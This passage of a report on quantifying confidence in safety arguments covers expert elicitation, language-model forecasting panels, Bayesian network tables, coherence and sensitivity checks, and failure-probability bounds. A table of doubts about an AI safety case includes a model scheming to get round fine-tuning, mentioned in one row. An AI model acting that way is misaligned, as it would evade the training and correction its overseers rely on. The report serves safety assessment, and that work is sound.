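To test the method, Barrett and colleagues gave the panel 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The questions appeared after December 1, 2023, and the model's training data ended that October, so that data could not have included the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans' final forecasts sometimes drew on six months or more of extra news. The panel tended to be wrong more often when the copies disagreed more, though the evidence for this was borderline.

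A panel can be well calibrated without being able to tell probable events from improbable ones, so Cooke's model scores information as well as calibration. The panel's answers were less extreme than those of the human forecasters. The questions also concerned public events, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to judging whether a safety argument is flawed.

The panel then estimated the probability of eight doubts about the safety case. Barrett and colleagues ran the whole process ten times, and the last column gives the standard deviation of the ten results:

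| Doubt | Probability | Spread over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Developers have a disincentive to shut a system down | 67% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks may stay secret | 69% | 5 points |
| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% | 4 points |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers can't see all later enhancements of the model | 62% | 7 points |
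| Attackers' own data undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| The model schemes to get round fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

If we take these figures at face value and assume the doubts are independent, the chance that none is justified is about 0.03%, which is too low to support the argument. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of the doubts as they work on a real case, and offer the figures as a guide to which to deal with first.

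The figures don't help much with that either. Seven of the eight are between 62% and 73%, although the doubts concern matters as different as commercial incentives and the secrecy of victims. All seven may be about equally probable, but a model that tends to answer "fairly likely" to any plausible worry would produce the same pattern. Some of the doubts, at least in this short form, are also too vague to have a clear probability. For example, it is hard to say what would make "serious attacks may stay secret" false.

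### Can language models replace the experts?

The case for eliciting probabilities from language models is mostly practical, since usable answers from human experts are hard to get. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people to get a panel of nine, and the malware workshop invited twenty and got five complete sets of usable answers. A language model can produce thousands of estimates cheaply and give a reason for each. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop of specialists, treats models as a possible supplement to human experts, or even a replacement, but notes that nobody has yet established how well calibrated the models' estimates are against known outcomes.

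The report also describes some recent work as promising because models' estimates correlated closely with human ones. Correlation is a weak test for this purpose. If human experts estimate three probabilities at 20%, 40% and 60%, and a model's estimates are 10%, 20% and 30%, the correlation is perfect, but each of the model's estimates is half the experts' figure.

Barrett and colleagues valued their method partly because its results are repeatable. The small spread over ten runs shows that an eleventh would probably give a similar answer, but more runs would only measure the model's opinion more precisely, without showing whether it is right. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) provides some evidence that consistent answers can be inaccurate. It compared the percentages that models and people attach to words such as "unlikely", and found that a model's consistency was only loosely related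 to its accuracy. The models put the words in much the same order as people did but attached higher probabilities to them. This matters in a safety case because much of the evidence is in words. If a test report describes a failure as "unlikely", a model that reads it may assume a higher probability than the writer meant.

Agreement between copies is no more reassuring than agreement between runs, because averaging leaves the errors that the copies share. If each of *n* panel members is typically wrong by *σ*, and the correlation between any two members' errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is

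*σ* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Suppose that *σ* is 15 percentage points. With 50 independent members, the average would typically be wrong by about 2 points. If the correlation is 0.5, it would typically be wrong by 10.7 points, about as much as the average of two independent members.

Nobody knows the real correlation for questions about safety, but it could easily be high. Copies of one model have learned from the same text, and a role such as "macroeconomist" gives a copy no new facts. Different companies' models also learn from much of the same text. In the ransomware scenario, the five invented experts disagreed less than the human ones did, and Murray and colleagues suspect that the invented experts may have been too similar. A second round did not noticeably improve the invented experts' estimates, whereas human panels usually improve, probably because people have different things to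 tell one another.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) put the malware workshop's questions to panels of language models. It reported that the models and the human experts disagreed most about the puzzle called Unbreakable. The models' estimates were between 51% and 61%, while the two human groups had averaged 30% and 39%. Some of the human experts had pointed out that this puzzle takes a long time because it is tedious, not because it requires much skill. The models may have taken the long solving time as a sign that the puzzle requires skill. If so, they all made the same mistake, and adding more copies of the models to the panels would not have corrected it.

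The models gave higher estimates than the people in that case, but much lower estimates of quantities in the ransomware scenario. An assessor therefore can't correct a model's answers by moving them all up or down by a fixed amount.

Newer models should do better than GPT-4o-mini. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that larger models gave better estimates, though extra reasoning before the answer did not always help. It recommends always correcting a model's ranges by conformal prediction, which widens them according to how far the model's ranges missed the truth on questions with known answers. It also recommends using at least 15 such questions. With exactly 15 questions and a target of 90% of ranges containing the truth, the usual rule is to extend every new range at both ends by the largest of the 15 misses.

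This correction works only if the new question is of the same kind as the 15, so, like Cooke's seed questions, it could help with B but not with the bottom row of the hospital's table. For a model, the answers must also be missing from its training data, so the hospital would need unpublished or very recent audits.

A language model, or at least its maker, may also have a conflict of interest. In the nine cyber scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how much danger current AI adds, and its own score on Cybench helped define "current". There is no sign that this affected the answers. But the hospital would not let the developer's engineer, however honest, supply probabilities, and it should be just as careful about a model made by the company whose system it is assessing.

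Before its panel meets, the hospital could still use a language model to look for ambiguous wording in the questions or suggest ways the test data might not represent the patients. Afterwards, the model could answer the same six questions as the panel. Where its answer is far from the panel's, the facilitator can ask the panel whether the model's reasons include anything they missed. The human answers should still go into the table, and the record should list the model's answers separately, as one source, however many copies the hospital ran.

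## Checking a table before relying on it

A completed table can contain contradictions or typing mistakes, or give an absurd answer in a case nobody tried. The hospital can look for these faults before its board sees a result. Most checks need only arithmetic and another conversation with the panel. The checks can't show that the entries are true, which would take data from real hospitals.

### Coherence

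The probability of a child must equal the average of its table entries, weighted by the probability of each row. So if an expert also estimates the child's probability directly, without seeing the calculated figure, the two numbers should agree.

Celeux, Corset and colleagues (2009), in *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions*, used this check for a network about wear in a reactor coolant component. They recommend asking for the overall probability of every statement, including those that the network could calculate. In one of their illustrations, an expert gives a statement C an overall probability of 0.25. C has one parent, A, with three states:

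| State of A | Probability of the state | Probability of C in that state | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.0165 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.1650 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |

The products add up to 0.1845 (the paper prints 0.183), not 0.25. The expert can't close the gap by changing only the entry for state 2. The other two rows contribute 0.1815, so state 2 would have to contribute the remaining 0.0685. Since state 2 has a probability of only 0.01, its entry would have to be 0.0685/0.01 = 6.85, but a probability can't exceed 1.

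Several other repairs are possible:

- Raising the entry for state 1 to 0.349. C then becomes more probable in state 1 than in state 2, which reverses the expert's order.
- Raising the entry for state 0 from 0.05 to 0.248.
- Multiplying all three entries by 0.25/0.1845, which gives 0.068, 0.339 and 0.407 and keeps their order and ratios.
- Keeping the entries and lowering the overall probability to 0.1845.

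Celeux and colleagues suggest changing an entry whose row is probable and whose value is well away from the overall probability. They apply this rule to state 1, although its entry equals the overall probability of 0.25. State 0 fits the rule better. All four repairs make the numbers agree, so the expert has to choose between them by going back to the reasons for each number.

Sometimes the error is clearly in the overall figure. In another of their illustrations, the expert gives C an overall probability of 0.05 and entries of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. The overall probability should be the average of the entries, weighted by the probability of each state. It could equal 0.05 only if the state with the 0.05 entry were certain, but that state has a probability of 1%.

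A common cause of incoherence is ignoring a negative condition. Asked for the probability that a non-smoker gets throat cancer, most experts give the figure for the whole population. But if smokers are more likely than average to get the disease, non-smokers must be less likely than average to get it. Experts could make the same mistake in the rows of the hospital's table where a support is false.

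The hospital can test those rows with a question that fixes only one parent: "In how many of 100 hospitals like ours with unrepresentative test data would the tool be acceptably safe?" The first assessor's table implies 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.68, or 68 hospitals in 100. If the assessor answers 50, the facilitator should ask whether they pictured less vigilant clinicians than the network specifies, or whether 0.80 is too high.

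Celeux and colleagues generally trust an expert's overall probability more than the conditional ones, because it is easier to judge. That makes sense for a component whose failures engineers have seen, but less sense for S. The hospital built a network because nobody could judge the tool's safety directly.

### Extreme cases

The next check is to set every support to false and ask whether the resulting probability is credible. The first assessor's table gives 0.20, which the panel can defend if the tool might still be safe in such a hospital. The noisy-AND version gave 0.73 and should be rejected immediately. In a larger network, the assessor should enter the worst result for every item of evidence, then make one support false at a time, because several failures together may hide an error in one table.

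Setting every support to true shows the highest confidence the network can produce, which is 0.95 for the second assessor. If the hospital requires 95% confidence, the tool can pass only if that assessor is certain of both A and B, and no real audit can provide certainty. The hospital should check this before paying for an audit.

It also helps to reason backwards from failure. Suppose the tool turns out not to be acceptably safe. The first assessor's table then gives these probabilities for the situation the hospital was in:

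| Test data | Clinicians | Contribution to doubt | Share of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | Catch errors | 0.72 × 0.01 = 0.0072 | 13% |
| Representative | Miss errors | 0.18 × 0.10 = 0.0180 | 31% |
| Unrepresentative | Catch errors | 0.08 × 0.20 = 0.0160 | 28% |
| Unrepresentative | Miss errors | 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.0160 | 28% |

A patient-safety officer may know that unsafe tools often fail for reasons the network leaves out, such as a bad software update. A 13% chance that an unsafe tool had both supports in place would then look too low, and the panel should reconsider the 0.99. People who can't say whether 0.99 is better than 0.97 may still know from experience why tools fail.

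### Sensitivity

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when an entry changes. In the hospital example, the change in P(S) is the change in the entry multiplied by the probability of its row, which is 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 or 0.02. Raising the top entry by 0.01 therefore raises P(S) by 0.0072, while the same change to the bottom entry raises it by only 0.0002.

These figures also show how wrong an entry would have to be to change the decision. Confidence is 0.9428, which is 0.0072 short of a 95% threshold. Dividing that gap by a row's probability gives the increase that would close it if only that row's entry changed. The increase is 0.01 for the top entry, 0.04 for representative data with inattentive clinicians, 0.09 for unrepresentative data with vigilant clinicians, and 0.36 for the bottom entry. Hardly anyone can distinguish a probability of 0.99 from certainty in a case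 like this, so the table does not support either a firm refusal or a firm approval at that threshold.

The bottom entry has the least influence for now, but the sensitivities change once an audit brings bad news:

| Entry | Now | Clinicians found to miss errors | Data found unrepresentative | Both found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
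| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1 |

If both supports have failed, confidence in the tool equals the bottom entry in the table. The board would then be deciding whether to suspend the tool, and could keep it in use if the panel had carelessly entered 0.70 instead of 0.20. The panel should therefore repeat the sensitivity analysis for every finding that might lead to a decision.

When a network reasons from effects back to causes, the result no longer moves in a straight line. Rohmer (2020), in *Uncertainties in conditional probability tables of discrete Bayesian Belief Networks*, gives a medical example. A brain tumour or a raised level of calcium in the blood can put a patient into a coma. Let *x* be the entry for the probability of a coma when calcium is raised but there is no tumour. For a patient with raised calcium who is not in a coma, the probability of a tumour is

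0.03 / (1.03 − *x*)

The original entry of 0.80 gives a result of 0.13. Lowering the entry to 0.65 reduces the result only to 0.08, but raising it to 0.95 increases the result to 0.38. If almost everyone without a tumour would be in a coma, a patient who is awake probably has a tumour. An assessor who tried only a lower value would wrongly conclude that the entry hardly matters.

Changing one entry at a time can also miss the combined effect of several modest errors. Suppose the hospital required confidence of at least 0.85. Replacing any one of the first assessor's entries with the second's would leave confidence at 0.889 or higher, but replacing all four would reduce it to 0.833. Rohmer notes that methods for varying many entries together can quickly become unmanageable in large networks. They are easy to use in small networks like the hospital's, so the hospital should use them.

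The diagram needs the same treatment as the entries. The example assumes that A and B are independent, but a badly run hospital may have both poor records and overworked clinicians. In the extreme case, clinicians miss errors whenever the data are unrepresentative. The overall probabilities of A and B stay at 0.9 and 0.8, but the probability that both are false rises from 0.02 to 0.10, and confidence becomes

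0.80 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.902

A missing arrow could lower confidence by four percentage points even if every entry stayed the same. It would also make the bottom entry five times as influential.

Leonelli and Smith (2025), in *The diameter of a stochastic matrix*, propose a measure for bounding such effects in advance. The diameter of a table describes how strongly the child depends on its parents. For a yes-or-no child, it is the difference between the largest and smallest entries, here 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79. If the assessor has put at most a fraction *e* of the probability in the wrong rows, the error in P(S) is at most 0.79*e*. Making A and B as dependent as in the example moves 0.16 of the probability to other rows, so P(S) could change by at most 0.126, and it actually changed by 0.041. The limit may be much too pessimistic, but the diameter is quick to calculate and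 shows which tables in a large network could pass on a serious error.

Hobbs and colleagues looked for shared causes after an incident. After a safety case had been issued, someone discovered that some test equipment had been out of calibration, which cast doubt on every result obtained with it. Hobbs and colleagues treat the confidence figures in a case as starting points and look at the proportion by which confidence falls. This is a sensible use of rough numbers, although the proportion still depends on the weights in the network.

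### Ranges instead of single entries

If an expert can't choose between 0.60 and 0.90, the panel can enter that range instead of the midpoint, 0.75, and calculate the lowest and highest confidence it allows. In the hospital's table, higher entries always mean higher confidence, so the lower ends of all the ranges give the lowest result and the upper ends give the highest. If each range runs from the second assessor's entry to the first's, P(S) lies between 0.833 and 0.943.

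That range is based on fixed probabilities for the parents. If the probability of A could be as low as 0.7 and that of B as low as 0.6, the lower limit would fall to 0.663. Each range contains every result that is possible if the true entries lie within their own ranges. It is not a 90% or 95% interval, and it does not show which results are more probable.

A range is especially useful where the panel knows almost nothing. Suppose the first assessor is happy with three entries but has no idea about the bottom one. Letting that entry vary from 0 to 1 gives a P(S) between 0.939 and 0.959. The hospital can reasonably accept that uncertainty if its threshold is 90%, but not if it is 95%, because the range includes results on both sides of 95%. If both supports fail, the range becomes 0 to 1, and the board can see from it that the panel has no basis for a figure.

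A credal network has ranges in its tables and represents all the ordinary networks with the same diagram and with entries within those ranges. Rohmer also describes evidential networks, in which experts can leave some of the probability unassigned. An expert who knows only that a statement is at least 80% probable assigns 0.8 to "true" and leaves 0.2 undecided, which gives a range from 0.8 to 1. In a study of terrorist attacks on a chemical storage plant, the two kinds of network gave the same results when used to carry uncertainty through to the answer. Evidential networks were easier to build because they can run on ordinary software.

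Both become harder to use as networks grow. Exact calculation in credal networks can take too long, and ranges are awkward to specify for nodes with many states. The alternative is to give each entry a probability distribution, usually a flexible curve between 0 and 1. This shows which results are more probable, but Rohmer warns that the choice of curve can make the experts' knowledge look more refined than it is. For a four-entry table, two hand calculations are enough.

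### Recalculating a published network

Someone other than the assessor should also recalculate the result from the written tables. Bloomfield and Rushby's software-testing network, for which they invented the numbers, shows what this can catch.

The network starts with the specification, which is correct with probability 0.99. The system is correct with probability 0.99 if the specification is correct and 0.50 if it is not. The standard for judging test results depends on the specification and on how testable it is:

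| Specification | Probability of high testability | Standard correct if testability is high | Standard correct if testability is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 99% | 70% |
| Incorrect | 20% | 2% | 1% |

A correct system passes its tests with probability 100% if the standard is correct and 50% if it is not. For a faulty system, the printed entries are 5% and 30%.

To find how often a faulty system passes, start with where faulty systems come from. A correct specification leads to a faulty system with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and an incorrect one with probability 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. So about a third of faulty systems have an incorrect specification. Averaging over testability, the standard is correct with probability 0.9755 for a correct specification and 0.012 for an incorrect one. For faulty systems as a whole, that makes it correct with probability

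(0.0099 × 0.9755 + 0.005 × 0.012) / 0.0149 = 0.652

A faulty system therefore passes with probability 0.652 × 0.05 + 0.348 × 0.30 = 0.137. But Bloomfield and Rushby report 33.07%.

Working backwards, the last entry would have to be (0.3307 − 0.0326)/0.3478 = 0.857 to give their figure. That is 30/35. With this entry, the recalculation matches all eight probabilities in their report:

| Probability | Reported | With 30% | With 30/35 |
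|---|---|---|---|
| *Testability not known* | | | |
| Faulty system passes | 33.07% | 13.70% | 33.07% |
| Correct system passes | 98.53% | 98.53% | 98.53% |
| System that passes is correct | 99.49% | 99.79% | 99.49% |
| System that fails is correct | 59.21% | 52.96% | 59.21% |
| *Testability known to be high* | | | |
| Faulty system passes | 13.33% | 7.58% | 13.33% |
| Correct system passes | 99.45% | 99.45% | 99.45% |
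| System that passes is correct | 99.85% | 99.91% | 99.85% |
| System that fails is correct | 36.33% | 34.86% | 36.33% |

The most likely explanation is a typing mistake. Hugin, the program used, has one cell for "pass" and another for "fail", which should have contained 30 and 70. If someone typed 30 and 5, the automatic rescaling that Fenton and colleagues describe would have turned them into 30/35 and 5/35. A rounded entry of 86% would give 33.17%, which does not match the result. The typing mistake is inferred from the results, and only the original file could confirm it.

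An ordering check might have caught the problem. With an entry of 30/35, a faulty system judged by an incorrect standard passes 86% of the time, while a correct system judged by the same standard passes only 50%. That could happen if one mistake in the specification misled the builders and the testers in the same way, but the printed table doesn't describe that situation.

The entry also affects how useful testing appears. With the reported results, a correct system is three times as likely to pass as a faulty one, and Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the tests are rather poor evidence. With the printed 30%, a correct system is seven times as likely to pass. Their advice to check testability still holds, because the check makes a faulty system less likely to pass. But it lowers that chance from 14% to 8% instead of from 33% to 13%, which could matter to a company deciding whether the check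 is worth its cost.

The network also has a coherence problem. Before adding testability, Bloomfield and Rushby put the probability of a correct standard at 95% for a correct specification and 2% for an incorrect one. Dividing the cases into high and low testability should not change these overall probabilities, but their later table implies 97.55% and 1.2%. Lowering the 99% entry to about 96.3% and raising the 2% entry to 6% would restore the original figures. Using the original figures with the 30/35 entry would only slightly change how often a faulty system passes its tests, from 33% to 34%, but would raise the probability that a system that fails its tests is correct from 59% to 73%.

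### Updating an entry from data

If relevant data arrive, the panel can combine them with an entry by counting its judgement as imagined cases, as Jackson and colleagues suggest for their phishing network. Suppose the panel holds the entry for representative data and inattentive clinicians, 0.90, with the weight of 10 cases. That amounts to nine hospitals where the tool is acceptably safe and one where it is not. A later study finds 20 real hospitals in this situation, and the tool is acceptably safe in 15. The new entry is

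(9 + 15) / (10 + 20) = 0.80

Confidence in S falls by 0.18 × 0.10, from 0.943 to 0.925. This result depends on the weight, so the panel should choose the weight before seeing the data. One way is to ask members how many real cases they would need to see before giving those cases as much influence as their own judgement.

The calculation always produces an answer, even when the data suggest that the original reasoning was wrong. If 0.90 were the true rate, a study of 20 hospitals would find 15 or fewer safe ones only about 4% of the time. The panel should look at the five failures before it accepts 0.80. If they all involve one type of scanner, the network may need another parent.

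Software may also report a slightly different figure, because a common method described by Drury and colleagues takes the most probable value of the entry after the update rather than the average. With the usual curve for nine imagined successes and one failure, this gives 23/28, or 0.82.

Rohmer cites tests on twelve public networks in which combining expert judgement with small samples gave better tables than using the samples alone. Adding experts' judgements about which entries are higher than others improved the tables further, and the method tolerated some mistakes in those judgements. So experts who don't trust their exact numbers can still help by ranking entries. But strong judgements can also pull a table away from good data.

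Data can update only the rows that describe the cases studied. Twenty hospitals with representative data and inattentive clinicians provide no direct evidence about hospitals where both supports have failed, so studying them would leave that row's 0.20 unchanged. The cases must also match the written definition of S, so a study that counts only missed cancers can't update an entry that covers needless biopsies as well.

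### What the record must contain

An outsider can challenge an entry only if the record shows what the entry means and why someone chose it. Published networks often omit this information. Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist in *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling* and applied it to 15 papers. Twelve described the numbers in their tables in some form, but only three made the network available online. Of the six papers that obtained numbers from experts, three described the procedure, three gave the number of experts and four gave the experts' fields. The sample is small and the scoring was approximate, but a reviewer would need the missing items first.

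The checklist takes about 20 minutes to complete. It asks for:

- the purpose of the network, and who built it and with what software
- a dictionary that defines every node and its states
- whether the arrows represent causes
- where the table entries are, and whether they came from experts, publications or data
- how many experts took part, what they specialise in and which procedure they followed
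- how the builders tested the network and its sensitivity, and whether they used different data or experts from those used to build it

This is enough for someone to repeat the work, but not always enough to dispute a particular number, because the checklist does not ask for the reason behind each entry. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, written for statistical studies in general, requires researchers to justify the probabilities they start from as well as state them. The hospital should do the same for its entries. Its record for one of them might look like this:

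| Item | Record |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Test data representative; clinicians catch fewer than nine in ten errors |
| Question | The exact wording, with the date and the version of the definition of S |
| Entry and range | 0.90, from 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Source | Named radiologist; no financial interest in the tool |
| Reason | The tool made few errors in the developer's tests |
| Evidence | Links to the test report and to the people and equipment behind it |
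| Earlier values | 0.85 before discussion; raised after the panel read the test report |
| Dissent | One member prefers 0.60 because clinicians are the main safeguard |
| Weight against data | 10 cases |
| Sensitivity | 0.18 now; 0.90 if an audit finds that clinicians miss errors |
| What would change it | Evidence that the tests left out the hardest scans |

With this record, a critic can point out that the developer's tests used easy scans, an objection the panel has to answer, instead of saying only that 0.90 seems high.

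Hobbs and colleagues attached the author, approver, equipment and dates to each item of evidence, so that a program could find everything affected by faulty evidence, such as one doubtful review. Entering these details by hand was tedious, so they suggest taking them automatically from the systems where companies already store their documents.

If a formula filled part of the table, the record should name the formula and mark which entries people set by judgement. Drury and colleagues add that builders who simplify a diagram to get the numbers should keep the simplified version, even if they show readers only the original, because auditors will want the reasons for each step.

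Rohmer organises the subject around three questions that a reviewer could ask about any network: how its builders limited the uncertainty in the tables, how they carried the remaining uncertainty through to the result, and how they tested whether the result depends on it. For the hospital, the answers would be the panel's procedure, the range from 0.833 to 0.943, and the sensitivity of each entry before and after bad news. The record should also include the network file, so a reviewer can compare the numbers the software used with the ones the panel approved.

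## Deciding between a table, a simpler bound and no number

The hospital could spend weeks convening a panel, recording its reasons and checking the results to fill a table of four entries. Before it starts, it can find out whether the table could change its decision.

To bound its confidence in S, the hospital needs only the top entry of the table, the probability that the tool is acceptably safe when the test data are representative and clinicians catch errors. The first assessor put this at 0.99. If nobody has judged the other three entries, confidence in S could be anywhere from 0.72 × 0.99 = 0.713, if they are all 0, to 0.713 + 0.28 = 0.993, if they are all 1. A threshold of 90% falls within this range, so the decision depends on the missing entries, and the hospital should ask for them.

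If audits had raised the probability of A to 0.99 and that of B to 0.98, the top row alone would contribute 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.96. The tool would pass even a 95% threshold whatever the other entries were, so the hospital could leave three-quarters of the table empty.

A full table is therefore most useful when the supports are in real doubt and each partly makes up for the loss of the other. The hospital also needs a full table to choose between better data and more vigilant clinicians, because that choice depends on the middle rows. If the supports share a cause, as the system and the test standard do in the software-testing example, it is worth building a network to represent that cause. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend simple formulas by default, and networks only for steps whose claims depend on one another in complicated ways. They expect drawing the diagram to show which steps those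 are.

### Product and sum of doubts

The simplest formulas take one probability for each supporting claim and give the probability that all the claims are true. The product method assumes that the claims are independent and multiplies their probabilities, so two claims at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. The sum of doubts method adds the claims' chances of being false, 0.1 and 0.2, and subtracts the total from 1, which gives 0.70. This method doesn't assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. The chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed this total, so 0.70 is a lower limit however the claims are related.

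Unlike the hospital's table, neither figure gives the confidence in S. The 0.72 is only the probability of the top row, in which A and B are both true. The table also includes the probability that the tool is safe in each row, and 0.23 of the first assessor's 0.943 comes from rows in which A or B is false. Using 0.72 as the confidence in S is the same as entering 1 in the top row and 0 in the others. That is correct for a claim that means "A and B are both true", but too pessimistic for one that could be true even if A or B is false.

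The pessimism grows with the size of the argument. Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. Its main claim is that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the model goes offline within a day after that. Each smaller claim has one figure for its evidence and another for a condition on which that evidence depends. A further condition covers the step from the three claims to the main one, making seven components.

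With illustrative probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9, the product is 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum of doubts gives a confidence of zero. Barrett and colleagues then calculated what each component would need for 95% confidence overall:

- Product: 0.95^(1/7) = 0.9927
- Sum of doubts: 1 − 0.05/7 = 0.9929

Each of the seven therefore needs about 99.3%, which Barrett and colleagues think would be extremely difficult to achieve for claims about future attacks and how people will respond to them. An argument with 100 such components would need about 99.95% for each. Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because every extra claim that is in any doubt lowers the result.

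Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the product is the right formula for this fragment. Each stage matters only if the earlier ones have succeeded, so multiplying the probabilities is exact if assessors estimate each one on that condition. The result is then low because the inputs are low. Assessors still have to judge whether the argument needs every claim, and whether their probabilities already take the earlier stages into account.

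### A formula for each kind of argument

Bloomfield and Rushby once used these two methods throughout an argument, but they now consider the results too low to be of much use. Their December 2025 method adds several other formulas. After reviewers check the argument's logic and resolve the objections to it, assessors estimate the probability of each bottom-level claim given its evidence, then work upwards. At each step they choose a formula based on how the supporting claims remove reasons for doubt.

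Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the formulas with three claims at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the claims are related | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional probabilities, 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (here 50%, 30% and 20%) | Weighted average | 0.865 |
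| One covers everything the others cover | Highest of the three | 0.9 |
| Independent ways of establishing the same thing | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

(Their printed sum for the weighted average swaps the last two claims, which would give 0.86.)

The assessor then multiplies the result by the confidence in a side claim, which states the condition for the step to be valid. For a weighted average, the condition might be that the shares cover all the risk without overlapping.

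The same three inputs can give anything from 0.55 to 0.997, so the choice of formula may matter more than the probabilities. Choosing a formula is in effect choosing a table that somebody has already filled in, as the hospital's two supports show:

| A | B | Product | Equal average | 1 minus product of doubts | First assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| true | false | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 |
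| false | true | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| false | false | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Confidence in S | | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.943 |

None of these formulas fits the hospital's argument. Each saves work when the table entries it produces are nearly right, as those from the product formula are for a chain of stages that must all succeed. The method lets assessors adjust a result by a factor of their own, but they need a reason for that factor, just as they would for a table entry.

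### Does the method escape the counterexamples?

Graydon and Holloway used counterexamples to show that many confidence calculations can give absurd results. Bloomfield and Rushby state that their method is not susceptible to these counterexamples, and the claim holds for the one about an incomplete hazard list. Their method multiplies the 90% confidence that engineers have eliminated the listed hazards by the 85% confidence that the list is complete, which gives 0.765. If assessors are almost certain that the list has gaps, the result is close to zero, as it should be.

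The answer is less clear when someone divides a claim into smaller ones. Two claims at 95% and 50% have an equally weighted average of 72.5%. Replacing the stronger claim with ten claims at 95% raises that average to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby's weighted formula is a better defence against this than their objection that such examples are contrived. If the weights represent shares of the risk, dividing a claim also divides its weight, so the result stays at 72.5%.

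Averaging can still mask a weak claim. Suppose a system has 20 equally weighted hazards, and assessors are 99% confident that each of 19 is under control and 85% confident that the last one is. Their average confidence is 98.3%, but if the system is safe only when all 20 are under control, confidence in its safety can't exceed 85%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their formulas are not very sensitive to one weak claim among many. They rely on the logical check to reject a claim in serious doubt, but they give no minimum probability for passing it, and reviewers might well accept a claim at 85%.

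A further problem is that adding a second source of evidence can lower the calculated confidence, as it does in one of Bloomfield and Rushby's own examples. Testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.995. The assessors are 90% confident in the side claim that the methods are diverse and independent enough, so the final result is 0.995 × 0.90 = 0.896. Bloomfield and Rushby comment that diversity adds little in such a case, but the result is lower than the 0.95 for testing alone.

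Multiplying by the side claim leaves no confidence at all if the methods turn out not to be independent. Yet the test results would still be there, and would still justify 95%. Taking that into account gives

0.90 × 0.995 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.99

This calculation is a two-row table. Here one extra judgement, about what remains if the side claim is false, corrects an error of more than nine percentage points.

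### A bound from a single belief

Sometimes a decision requires a limit on how often a system fails. In the early 1990s, British regulators had to decide whether to license Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor with a software-based protection system. Bishop and colleagues recount that the system was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review then found that one in 1,000 would be sufficient for the plant as a whole, and the regulators accepted the system on that basis.

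At one stage, some of those involved seem to have reasoned that if they were fairly confident the probability of failure on a demand was at most one in 10,000, they could treat a bound of one in 1,000 as certain. Bishop and colleagues worked out when such reasoning is justified. Their method requires an expert to state only one belief, with confidence 1 − *x*, that the probability of failure on a demand is at most *y*. The expert need not say how the belief is spread below or above *y*.

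Without test results, this belief gives the worst-case bound from the first section, *x* + *y* − *xy*. The bound assumes that the system's failure probability is exactly *y* if the expert's claim is true, and that the system always fails if the claim is false. For an expert with 99% confidence in a failure probability of at most 0.0005, the bound is 0.010495, or about one in 95. Bishop and colleagues consider it too cautious to be useful by itself.

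It becomes much more useful once the system has passed some tests. A system that always fails can't pass even one, so after *n* passes the worst case moves the doubt to some smaller failure probability, *z*. By Bayes' theorem, the bound becomes

[(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)^*n* × *y* + *x*(1 − *z*)^*n* × *z*] / [(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)^*n* + *x*(1 − *z*)^*n*]

where *z* takes whatever value makes the result largest. After only 50 passes, the expert's bound falls from 0.010495 to 0.000573, or about one in 1,700.

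For the hospital, testing has a larger effect than any change to its table. Suppose again that "acceptably safe" means fewer than one harmful error in 10,000 patients. Before any testing, the two assessors' bounds are one patient in 17 and one in six. If the tool then handles 500 patients without a harmful error, the bounds fall to about one in 7,000 and one in 4,200. The assessors still disagree about the table, but both bounds are now below one in 1,000, so a board that only needs to meet that limit no longer has to decide which assessor is right.

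The calculation also depends on the judgements that the tests represent real use and that someone would notice every failure. The hospital would find it hard to be sure that every failure would be noticed, because a missed cancer may not be discovered for years.

However many tests the system passes, the bound never falls below the expert's original *y*, unless the expert also gives a probability that the system has no faults at all. If the expert in the example puts that probability at 50%, the formula for this case gives a bound of about 0.00032 after 50 passes. The bound also applies only to a single demand. The chance of surviving many demands has a different worst case, so it needs a separate calculation.

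### Recording ignorance separately

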